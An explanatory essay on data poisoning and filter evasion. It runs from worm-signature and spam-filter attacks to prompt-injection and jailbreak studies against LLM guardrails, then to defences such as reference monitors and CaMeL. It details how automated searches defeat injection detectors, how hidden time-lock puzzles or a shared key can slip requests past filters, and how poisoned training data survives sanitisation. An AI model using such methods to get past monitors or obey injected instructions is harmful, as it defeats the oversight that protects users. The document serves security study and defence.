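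A worm's author decides what its samples have in common. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that a worm could carry irrelevant features that a signature-learning system would mistake for essential ones. The resulting signature was too narrow, so later copies of the worm without those features got past it. Like the attack on SpamBayes, this one needed no false labels, because every sample really was a worm.

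Newsome and colleagues modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. Without the misleading features, one signature generator would have stopped the worm after 4,990 infections. With them, the worm reached 330,000 machines, even though the model assumed that every machine received each new signature instantly. A second kind of generator, which weighed features by probability as SpamBayes does, resisted this attack. A different attack could force a choice between blocking some legitimate traffic and missing every copy of the worm.

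Attackers can also make a signature generator produce rules that are too broad. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed how to make such a system block the legitimate traffic of the network it was protecting. In a later paper, they argued that the obvious remedy of checking each new signature against a collection of normal traffic before using it doesn't work when the traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice. They also presented two attacks that this check couldn't stop.

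Software wrote all of these signatures, but attackers have also misled antivirus companies, which employ plenty of people who might notice something odd. In March 2013, Microsoft's customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined printer software. Dennis Batchelder, the company's antimalware research director, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to work out why. Someone had put malicious code into a copy of a legitimate file. Microsoft had correctly ruled the altered copy malicious, but its program then quarantined the original because the two looked so similar. Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad, but nobody identified the culprit.

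Some companies needed even less persuasion to flag harmless files. In an experiment it made public in 2010, Kaspersky told VirusTotal, which shares verdicts among security companies, that ten harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared the files dangerous. Its Russian competitor Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified files and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did, Dr.Web's chief executive Boris Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Kaspersky and Dr.Web both wanted to show that their rivals were copying, so their accounts aren't neutral, but Microsoft's experience also suggests that the industry trusted shared samples too much.

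A fixed filter resists poisoning because nobody changes it in response to material from attackers. If staff compile a word list from a company policy and revise it only when the policy changes, attackers can't influence the list, even if the policy changes every month. But if staff extend the list each evening after reading the day's attacks, attackers can influence what they add, although careful staff will make this difficult.

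The drawback of this protection is that the filter doesn't learn from attacks, which are the best evidence of what it misses. Without using that evidence, staff can still look for gaps or pay testers to do so, but they will probably miss some that attackers find.

Newsome and colleagues suggested a way for a filter to learn with less risk of being steered by an attacker. Software can watch a vulnerable program while a worm is taking it over and identify which parts of the worm's message made the attack succeed. A signature built from those parts is harder to manipulate, because the worm can't work without them and irrelevant features don't affect the outcome. The method suits worms well because software can observe a break-in. It is less clear what software would have to observe to learn why a piece of spam persuaded its reader.

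### Defences for filters that keep learning

The operator of an updated filter can vet the training data, test each new version before using it, keep old versions to go back to, and limit how much any one source contributes. Each of these measures helps but has a known weakness.

Vetting can work well against crude attacks. The antivirus company AVG received waves of doctored samples for about four years. It told Reuters that they stopped after it set up filters to screen for them and improved its detection engine. But checking labels isn't enough, because the spam that corrupted SpamBayes and the worms that misled the worm systems were correctly labeled. The operator also has to ask what the filter will learn from a sample.

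Operators with too much data to read often discard examples that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five automated methods for doing this. The methods stopped all the existing attacks tested, none of which took such defences into account. New attacks designed to look normal got through, and with only 3% of the data poisoned, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, which is more than most real attackers would know.

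More recent work on language models is less encouraging. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that a defender can't filter out of a dataset even when they know exactly how the attacker inserted it. The poison survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well as the data.

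Testing the new version is one such audit. Bursztein advises operators to build a "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal content, which a classifier must judge accurately before it goes into use. He also recommends running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to measure how much the results change. Testing on 200 legitimate emails would easily have exposed the broad attack on SpamBayes, because the filter would have misclassified about 72 of them. It would have exposed the targeted attack only if those emails happened to include one like the competitor's bid. Antivirus companies have the same difficulty with their collections of known good files. Dr.Web tests against one, but Sharov admitted to KrebsOnSecurity that it still sometimes flags harmless files, since no collection can be complete.

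If a bad version gets through the tests, the operator can go back to an earlier one. This limits the damage only after someone notices the problem, and a targeted attack may go unnoticed for a long time. If the poison arrived gradually, the operator may not know which saved version was the last clean one. Going back also discards whatever the filter has since learned about real attacks. It works only if the operator can still reach the filter, which eScan could not do on the affected machines.

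A filter can limit each source's influence without recognising which examples are poisoned. Bursztein suggests capping the number of examples any user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from someone who reports a lot. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so skewing one component doesn't necessarily skew the final decision. But a cap per user protects less when new accounts are easy to get, and Bursztein notes that criminals routinely buy accounts and internet addresses on black markets.

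The operator can set the cap as a percentage or a number, and the better choice depends on the attack. In SpamBayes, the percentage matters because the score formula uses the fraction of spam that contains a word. If there is ten times as much honest mail, the attacker has to send about ten times as much to have the same effect. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, extra honest data gave almost no protection. A fixed number would be safer against these backdoors, because a 1% cap would allow 100 poisoned documents in a collection of 10,000 and 100,000 in a collection of ten million.

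Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a mathematical guarantee. Their method divides the training data into separate groups, trains one classifier on each group, and takes the majority vote. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, each poisoned example can affect only a limited number of classifiers. Suppose 50 classifiers judge a message and 40 vote to block it. If each poisoned example lands in one group, an attacker has to flip 15 votes to produce a tie, so 14 poisoned examples can't change the verdict, whatever they contain.

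However, each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which tends to make it less accurate. The strength of the guarantee also varies greatly with the task. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the verdicts on at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. On a set of small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, the figure was only nine. If each user could contribute only one example, an attacker would need ten accounts to exceed that.

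## How attackers find and reuse gaps in a filter that stays the same

The "permanent known target" argument depends on attackers being able to find a filter's gaps without much effort. They usually search by trial and error, submitting an item, seeing whether it gets through, then changing it and trying again. Each attempt adds to the effort, which is more worthwhile if the attacker can use the result many times.

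A simple spam filter might add up points for the words in a message and block any message that scores 5 or more. Some words that are common in ordinary mail subtract 0.5 each. If a spammer's message scores 6, adding two of these words lowers the score to 5 and the filter still blocks it, but adding a third lowers it to 4.5 and the message gets through.

The spammer sees only the verdicts, so the first two words seem to have no effect. Trying every set of three words from a list of 1,000 would take about 166 million attempts. The search is much easier with a message that the filter only just blocks. If the message scores 5.2, any word that subtracts 0.5 lowers the score to 4.7 and changes the verdict, so the spammer can test the words one at a time and finish the list in 1,000 attempts.

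### The cheapest change that works

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this kind of search into a mathematical problem. They describe an item as a list of *n* features, such as which words a message contains. The attacker has a preferred item, perhaps the message that sells the most, and every departure from it has a cost:

*cost(x) = c₁|x₁ − t₁| + c₂|x₂ − t₂| + … + cₙ|xₙ − tₙ|*

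Here *t* is the preferred item, *x* is the altered one, and each *c* is the cost of changing one feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would cost a spammer more than removing most other words. The "minimal adversarial cost" is the lowest cost of any item that the filter allows.

The attacker starts with one blocked item and one allowed item, can submit anything, and sees only whether the filter blocks it. Lowd and Meek asked whether such an attacker can, in a reasonable number of attempts, find an allowed item that suits its purpose almost as well as the best allowed one. By "reasonable" they meant a number that grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², rather than exponentially.

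A linear filter, like the toy filter, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks anything above a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, an attacker can find a change that gets past the filter and is within any chosen percentage of the smallest that would work. If each feature is simply present or absent and all changes count equally, the attacker can get past with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

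Lowd and Meek also proved that, for this kind of filter, deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But an attacker doesn't need to solve that problem to evade the filter with few changes to the message.

A filter that never changes can still be hard to search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that allows only two messages, which nobody could use for ordinary mail. An attacker who knows one of the messages can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

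To test the theory, the researchers trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. A simulated attacker then tried to disguise spam by changing words, 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. When the attack worked, the number of words changed was usually within 17% of the minimum needed and never more than 50% above it. The median number of attempts ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the combination. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack couldn't start because the attacker found no single word that changed the verdict.

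In an attack that uses thousands of test messages, the spammer has to learn whether each one got through. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) pointed out that a defender can defeat such attacks by giving spammers no feedback, for example by not sending non-delivery reports. This works for a private mail server, but a spammer can open an account on a public mail service and see which messages arrive.

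The filter could also give wrong answers at random. Lowd and Meek doubted that this would help much, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. The wrong answers would let in some spam and block some legitimate mail.

### Evading a filter without mapping it

Barreno and colleagues had warned that an attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary a filter uses might need an impractical number of attempts to map it. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that an attacker can evade a broad family of filters without mapping the boundary.

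In this family of filters, either the blocked items or the allowed items form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. The family includes linear filters and anomaly detectors that allow anything within a certain distance of normal traffic. The number of attempts needed to map a convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but finding a way across it that requires little change to the attack can take far fewer attempts.

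Suppose the items a filter blocks form a convex set, and an attacker wants to know whether a $10 change could get an item through. The attacker spends the whole $10 on one feature at a time, once increasing it and once decreasing it. With 1,000 features, this takes at most 2,000 attempts. If one gets through, $10 is enough. If the filter blocks them all, it also blocks every mixture of these changes because the set is convex, so no change costing $10 or less will work.

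The attacker can then try a higher or lower amount. If the cheapest evasion is known to cost between $1 and $100, six rounds are enough to find one that costs at most 10% more than the minimum. Those rounds take at most 12,000 attempts in total, and Nelson and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000.

This result depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. If the changes to each feature are added up, as in Lowd and Meek's formula, the search is efficient. If size is the straight-line distance from the original item, small changes spread over many features produce a relatively small total, and testing one feature at a time can miss them. In the same example, guaranteeing an evasion within 10% of the smallest change that works would then take more than 10³⁷⁹ attempts in the worst case. The attacker could still get within about 32 times that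 minimum by the simple method, which might be enough for someone willing to change the item a great deal.

The theory also favors attackers by assuming that they know which features the filter uses, that they can submit any combination of those features, even one that doesn't correspond to a real email, and that the filter doesn't change during the search. Nelson and colleagues left open whether an attacker could succeed against a filter that learns while being probed.

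### Using the same gap again

Once the spammer has found three words that work against the toy filter, those words keep working as long as the weights stay the same. Together they subtract 1.5 points, so the spammer can also add them to any other message that scores at least 5 but less than 6.5, and it will get through.

An update may or may not put an end to this:

| Filter | Original message | Three added words | Total | Verdict |
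|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 6 | −1.5 | 4.5 | Allowed |
| After an update that ignores those words | 6 | 0 | 6 | Blocked |
| After an update that penalises a phrase in the message | 6.4 | −1.5 | 4.9 | Allowed |

Both updates respond sensibly to the spam, but only the first closes the gap.

In a second study from 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for words that would help any spam message get through. They measured how many words an attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam past each filter:

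| Search | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts, only public word counts | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search | 59 words after about 3,100 attempts | 20 words after about 4,300 attempts |
| Thorough search | 29 words after about 62,000 attempts | 9 words after about 69,000 attempts |

The naive Bayes filter weighs words by frequency, much as SpamBayes does, whereas the maximum entropy filter chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail but easier to attack, because it gave some words very large weights.

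The attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on mail that included disguised spam. After retraining, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks, even when spammers used the same words.

The test favoured the defender, because the simulated attacker didn't search for new words after the filters changed. It showed that retraining can make the words an attacker has already found useless, but not that finding new ones would take as much effort. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

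### What a gap is worth

Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 to find a gap in a filter. If the attacker can use the gap for 100,000 messages, the search adds 1 cent to the cost of each. If the filter changes and closes the gap after 1,000 messages, the search adds $1 to the cost of each. A spammer who earns 5 cents per message before the cost of the search would make $4,000 in the first case and lose $950 in the second.

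In general, ignoring the cost of sending the messages, the search pays if

*N × v > S*

where *S* is the cost of the search, *v* is the value of each item that gets through, and *N* is the number that get through before the gap closes. Updating a filter protects it mainly by reducing *N*. Lowd and Meek used similar reasoning about the size of the target. They thought 100,000 test messages a reasonable price for reaching 10 million inboxes, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A small company's own filter may therefore be a poor target even if it never changes, while a filter built into a popular product is a good one.

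The argument for updating fails if the update doesn't close the gap. Even if the operator changes the filter every day, *N* keeps growing until a change happens to stop the attack.

Fixing a filter after a successful attack is too late if the attacker needs to succeed only once. If a company's customer records are worth $50,000 to an attacker, spending $1,000 to find a gap in the filter is profitable even if the operator closes the gap an hour later. Similarly, if someone gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the explanation remains useful after the company patches the jailbreak.

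Later searches may cost less than the first. The spammer who beat the toy filter has learned that ordinary words can offset suspicious ones, and can go straight to looking for more ordinary words that work. If the next search costs $100, it adds only 10 cents to each of the next 1,000 messages.

### Twelve defences that did not change

The theory covers filters with simple mathematical boundaries, but a language model's boundaries are not simple. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether attackers can still search such boundaries. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others meant to stop prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for.

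The study used four families of attack. Gradient methods calculate which small changes to a text bring the model closer to the attacker's goal. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes. Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising attempts again and again, and the fourth family relies on people. Nasr and colleagues chose the methods that seemed most likely to work against each defence. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

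| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the new automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate learned detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

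Attackers got past learned detectors as well as defences based on written prompts, so training a defence helped little if it then stayed the same. With PIGuard, the most resistant detector, an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) completed only 39% of its normal tasks, compared with 74% without any defence. Nasr and colleagues doubted that PIGuard would remain resistant if its operator reduced false positives to a practical level.

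The search program needed few attempts when it succeeded. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13. PIGuard raised this to 46, and the highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. These medians exclude scenarios in which the program failed after 800 attempts. They are still far below the thousands of attempts in the spam experiments, partly because the program had more information. It could see how the agent responded and, for the detectors, a confidence score.

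Data Sentinel and MELON rely on hidden test prompts, which are the part of a filter most like a secret key. Data Sentinel tests whether the model repeats a secret string, but the attackers produced text that redirected the model and still let it pass the test.

MELON checks for injected instructions by running the agent a second time with a different, harmless task. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the text it was reading and not from the user. Attackers succeeded in 76% of cases when they knew nothing about this design and in 95% when they knew it in full, so hiding the design gave some protection but did not stop most attacks.

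People did better than the search program. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and in every scenario at least one of them succeeded. The program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted. This comparison favors the humans because it counts a success by anyone. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed. No more than 2.4% got past the MELON filter on any model, but a large group of people who could keep trying still defeated it.

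Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether the defences could be broken, not what resources that would take. A real operator might have closed an account after a dozen suspicious attempts. The researchers also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most scenarios.

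Every defence in the study stayed the same during the attacks. The study therefore gives strong evidence that attackers can find gaps in static defences, but it doesn't measure the effect of updating them. If PIGuard's developers had retrained it after the first successful attacks, later attacks might have become harder, or attackers might have needed another 46 attempts to get past it again.

### Newer tests and stronger attackers

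Later tests have mostly also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though not always by as much. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On one small model, the average success rate of the best attack against each defence rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on another model it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These attacks may have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, so the lower figures aren't evidence that the defences have improved.

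One fixed defence did hold up in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested attacks meant to make models reveal secrets. It was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before delivering it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The filter probably did so well because recognising a leaked secret is a much narrower task than recognising every text that might cause a leak.

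Researchers have also proposed defences that evolve alongside attacks, but their tests provide little evidence about updating a defence during use. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a guard model through repeated rounds of attack and defence, then freeze it for testing. The guard can revise its instructions to the protected model after a bad response, but it doesn't use information from one user's attack to defend against the next. *CoER* (2026) also trains an attacker and a defender together, and one of its tests freezes the defender while the attacker keeps learning.

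The most recent evidence comes from tests of models themselves, without separate guardrails. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that attacks from an earlier public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Searching for new attacks still worked, however. The researchers had 16 AI agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after all 320.

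A frozen model can also become easier to beat because attackers get better tools. When three older Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon withstood all of their first 150 attempts in every scenario. When the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, the defender's success rate fell to 87%. An unchanged defence may therefore fail a year after passing every test at release.

Kurakin and colleagues also measured how much attackers gain from past successes, which bears on a question that Lowd and Meek had asked in 2005: will the knowledge that defeats a filter today be of any use tomorrow? The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the figures are the shares of scenarios in which it withstood 150 attempts:

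| What the attacker could reuse | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 35% |
| Strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model | 73% | 34% |
| Strategies that had just worked on the same model | 61% | 5% |

Strategies that had worked against the older model helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the stronger one. Strategies that had recently worked against the same model helped both, and with them the stronger attacker almost always succeeded. This was a single experiment with 100 scenarios, and the two collections of strategies may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that attackers learn much more from a target that stays the same than from its predecessor. Replacing a model also seems to do little to stop a capable attacker from starting again, since the stronger attacker beat Gemini 3.8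 Flash in 65% of scenarios without any earlier strategies to reuse.

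## Which fixed rules can be complete

The fixed filter that held up against every attack only had to catch leaked secrets, which is a narrower job than recognising anything harmful. A rule such as "block text that helps someone build a weapon" requires recognising bad content, and its target is open-ended because people can phrase such text in endless ways and its danger may depend on who reads it. A rule such as "this program may not send mail to addresses outside this list" restricts what a system can do. Its target is exact, so a computer can apply it by comparing two strings.

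A rule is complete if it stops everything its author wants it to stop. A rule that blocks everything is trivially complete, so the important question is whether a complete rule can still let ordinary work through. Several researchers have argued that recognition rules can't do both. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, and one of the arguments doesn't support its conclusion.

### Programs and text that a filter cannot judge

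In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen argued that nobody can write a perfect virus detector. Suppose a detector could examine any program and always predict correctly whether it would spread copies of itself. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector reports that it is harmless, and does nothing if the detector reports a virus. The detector would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

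The argument assumes that the detector must always give an answer and must never miss a virus or raise a false positive, so it doesn't show that viruses must escape detection. A detector that misses nothing would flag Cohen's program, which would then do nothing, making the flag a false positive. Updating the detector doesn't avoid the problem, since a programmer can build a new contrary program around each new version.

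Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They start from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general method can answer a question about what a program does, rather than how its code looks, for every program unless the answer is always the same. People ask chatbots to write programs, so a filter that must decide whether a program's behaviour is acceptable faces a problem with no general solution. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but note that checking what programs do is hard in practice too.

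Their second result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answers into any reversible code a user describes, and that a harmful text stays harmful when encoded if the user can decode it. It also assumes that the filter sees only the answer and has no information about which codes the user knows. Suppose the filter allows a soup recipe and forbids instructions for making a poison. Some reversible code turns the poison instructions into the soup recipe. The user may know that code, so the recipe may be the encoded instructions, and the filter must forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed text, so the only consistent filters allow everything or nothing.

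A user would normally need both texts to construct such a code, and someone who already has the instructions gains nothing from disguising them. Glukhov and colleagues avoid this objection with a more extreme case, in which a filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". A capable model can still convey any text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 answers. An operator might well notice that many, and a filter that also reads the user's prompts might catch the request. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result for outputs doesn't cover filters that combine prompts and answers.

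A filter can also classify every item correctly and still fail. A user might ask for several ordinary functions in separate conversations and combine them into ransomware, although they would need to know how the parts fit together.

One workaround that Glukhov and colleagues describe is to limit prompts and answers to a finite list of approved templates, which designers could check in advance. An email assistant, for example, might be able to return only forms such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]". This restricts what the assistant can produce instead of trying to recognise harmful text, and it would block nearly everything that people use a chatbot for.

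### Messages that a faster filter cannot read

Operators usually want a guardrail that uses less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that an attacker could exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

As a small example, suppose the puzzle is to square 2 ten times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, and keep the remainder, which is 4. The answer is then 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves little work here. But with a divisor hundreds of digits long and a billion squarings, the puzzle's maker still gets the answer almost at once,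 while cryptographers assume that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

In the proof, the answer to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits, so an attacker can use them to choose between equally natural wordings in an innocent-looking prompt, such as "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that doesn't have time for the squarings can't tell this prompt from an ordinary one.

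Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it can't simply block everything. They conclude that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can both block the harmful prompts and accept the innocent ones. Retraining the filter wouldn't change this, because the theorem covers every filter that is fast enough to be worth using.

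The proof's weakness is that it covers only "some models". The model it uses searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and there is no evidence that any chatbot does this. Ball and colleagues admit that the model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a fair warning to anyone who wants a proof that their filter is safe with a model they don't trust, but it doesn't show that a filter for a particular chatbot must fail.

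This theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but the operator would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Such a filter might still fail if the model is secretly working with the attacker. Ball and colleagues show that when the two share a secret key, no efficient filter can find the hidden requests, even one that runs for longer than the model.

They also prove that, for any model, there could be a second model whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. The harm here is something neither the model nor the filter can check directly, such as the result of carrying out a complicated business plan. The theorem doesn't apply where harmful answers are easy to recognise.

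### Gödel's theorem and the case for updating

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of NIST extends this theorem to guardrails and concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

His proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt that the policy blocks:

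1. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
2. Imagine a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which it finds a proof of the statement.
3. This program needs about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code. If *n* is 1,000,000 and the code takes 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long.
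4. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction.
5. The search therefore never succeeds, and the statement has no proof even where it is true.

Applying this to attacks is a problem because the statement that nobody can prove is about the length of a program, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether the filter blocks it. A filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that would output it. The policy blocks every prompt in the proof, because Vassilev defines the set that way.

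The proof applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt. The set of prompts it blocks is the set of all prompts, which is infinite, so every step still works. Vassilev himself reuses the proof for this set to argue that there are truths AI systems can never prove. But no prompt gets past this filter, so the theorem can't show that every filter has gaps.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, where prompts have a maximum length. In one case he considers, programs of *n* bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt. This happens when *n* is somewhat larger than the longest prompt, because a program can contain the prompt and print it. The statement is then false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never accepts a proof of the statement, but being unable to prove a false statement is not a limitation.

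Every useful filter for ordinary language may well have gaps. The evidence for this comes from experiments in which attackers found gaps, not from this proof.

NIST announced the proof in June 2026 as support for moving to a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of security. If the theorem does show that every finite set of guardrails has gaps, then an updated set has gaps too, because it is still finite. Vassilev makes a similar point about mathematical rules in the announcement, saying that you can add more, "but you're back to where you started".

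The theorem would at least rule out a perfect filter that never needs updating. To justify continuous updating, NIST also needs the premise that updates make attacks require more resources. Vassilev supplies it when he says the goal is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. In his article, he writes more cautiously that adding newly discovered prompts to the policy "may be effective". Its effectiveness depends on how fast defenders find and close gaps and how many resources attackers need to find new ones, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on either.

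NIST also recommends limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. That doesn't require recognising the attack.

### Restricting what a program can do

The standard design for a rule that restricts a program is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It is a checkpoint between a program and the resources it requests, such as files or a network connection. The program must not be able to go around it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

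Suppose a company lets an AI agent send email only to 20 listed addresses, and a monitor checks each message against the list. This rule is complete if three conditions hold. The agent must have no way around the monitor, such as posting messages through a web browser. It must be unable to tamper with the monitor, for example by editing the list. And the monitor's code must be short enough for people to verify that it compares addresses correctly, which they couldn't do with a million lines. An attacker may then persuade the agent to write to a new address, but the monitor will block the message.

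*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) distinguishes a monitor from an ordinary guardrail. The case for a guardrail is that the model probably won't obey an attacker, whereas a monitor limits the set of permitted actions whatever the model does. In the paper's simulations, a combination of defences that included a monitor let through 2 of 156 attacks with one small model and 12 of 156 with a larger one. With both models, all the successful attacks exploited the same task, which the policy permitted.

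The list of 20 permitted addresses is an example of default deny, which means blocking whatever the rules don't explicitly permit. An attacker can get past a list of 500 forbidden addresses by registering a new address, but the list of permitted addresses blocks the new address without an update. The permitted list does need an update when the company gets a new customer. If nobody adds the customer, the list blocks legitimate messages and somebody is likely to complain, whereas attackers who find an omission in a list of forbidden addresses have every reason not to report it.

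Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included default deny among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under the name "fail-safe defaults". An operator could apply them to the email agent like this:

| Principle | Application to an email agent |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the checking program short |
| Fail-safe defaults | Permit the listed addresses and block all others |
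| Complete mediation | Check every message, including replies and forwards |
| Open design | Assume that attackers know the rule |
| Separation of privilege | Require two people to approve changes to the list |
| Least privilege | Give the agent only the files its task requires |
| Least common mechanism | Keep different users' agents and data apart |
| Psychological acceptability | Make it easy for staff to request a new address |

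Open design is Kerckhoffs's principle, and it causes less trouble here than it does for a word list. Attackers who read the list of permitted addresses learn where mail can go, but they still can't send it anywhere else. (They might break into one of the 20 accounts, which the rule does nothing to prevent.)

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

A fixed list isn't enough when an agent has to use information from text that an attacker may have written. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes could replace the address or add their own instructions.

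CaMeL is a design for such agents, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on an earlier idea of the programmer Simon Willison, who wanted to keep the model that makes decisions away from untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

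1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program calculates from a value inherits its labels.
4. Before each use of a tool, a security policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and permits or blocks the action. If an address from the notes isn't one the user trusts, the system can ask the user to approve it.

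*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. First, untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a new one. Second, the policy applies to every use of a tool. Neither part depends on recognising an attack. But CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the information is true, so a misleading document can still produce a misleading summary.

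Security of this kind can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on 16 simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the tasks and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. With them off, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with another, but a few attacks succeeded. As a rough comparison, *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that an undefended agent using a third model completed 86.6% on the same set of banking tasks, while 4.3% of attacks succeeded.

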